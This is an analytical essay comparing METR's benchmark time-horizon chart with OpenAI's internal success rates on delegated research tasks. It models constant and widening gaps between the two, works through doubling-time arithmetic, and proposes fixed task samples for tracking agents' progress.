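OpenAI's own agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so an 80% horizon of several hours on the METR chart does not mean that agents will finish four out of five real research tasks of that length unaided. The chart is commonly misread that way. Bad data, unclear requests and dead ends are a normal part of research, so a manager deciding how much supervision agents need should rely on OpenAI's internal figure. METR's figure is better for comparing models, because every model faces the same tasks.

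A direct comparison would need task times measured in the same way and a single standard for success. For example, METR could take a random sample of tasks from OpenAI's logs, pay newcomers to attempt them, and grade the people and the agents in the same way.

### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose the horizon on real work is always 1/g of the benchmark horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the real-work line is then parallel to the benchmark line and log₂ g doublings below it. The real-work horizon has the same doubling time but reaches each level later. If g is 33 and the doubling time is 131 days, the delay is about 22 months.

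If the gap itself doubles every G months and the benchmark horizon doubles every D months, the doubling time for real work, R, is given by

1/R = 1/D − 1/G

The table shows a benchmark horizon that doubles three times a year, with a gap that starts at 32.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Real work, gap stays at 32 | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |
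| Real work, gap doubles each year | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |

With a constant gap, the benchmark gives the correct growth rate for real work but the wrong level. With the widening gap, the horizon on real work still grows exponentially, but it doubles only twice a year. If the gap doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, the horizon on real work wouldn't grow at all.

METR's results in other domains look more like a constant gap. The errors in human task times that ErnestScribbler could test do too, since they changed the horizons far more than they changed the doubling time.

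The merge study gives weak evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates is widening. Merge rates improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, though METR considers this result only suggestive. The widening may also depend on the scale used to measure it. If a benchmark score rises from 20% to 50% while the merge rate rises from 10% to 31%, the gap grows from 10 points to 19, but the odds of success quadruple on both measures.

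In OpenAI's figures, how fast the gap widens depends on the success rate. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, a doubling time of about 5 months. The reported doubling time for TH2 is 3.6 months, so the gap at 50% would double roughly every 13 months. At 80%, the implied horizon barely grew, and the gap would double in less than 5 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening rapidly therefore rests on the 80% success rate, where this estimate is least reliable.

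Changes in what researchers delegate make even the 50% trend uncertain. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. With equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the total, the rate would rise to 63% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide real progress.

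A fixed sample of real tasks would remove this problem. OpenAI could save a few hundred of the tasks its researchers delegated in one month, along with the code and data as they stood, and run every new model on them. Any rise in scores would have to come from the agents or their harness. The sample would gradually become less typical of current research, so OpenAI would need to add a new one each year and run some older models on both the old and new samples.
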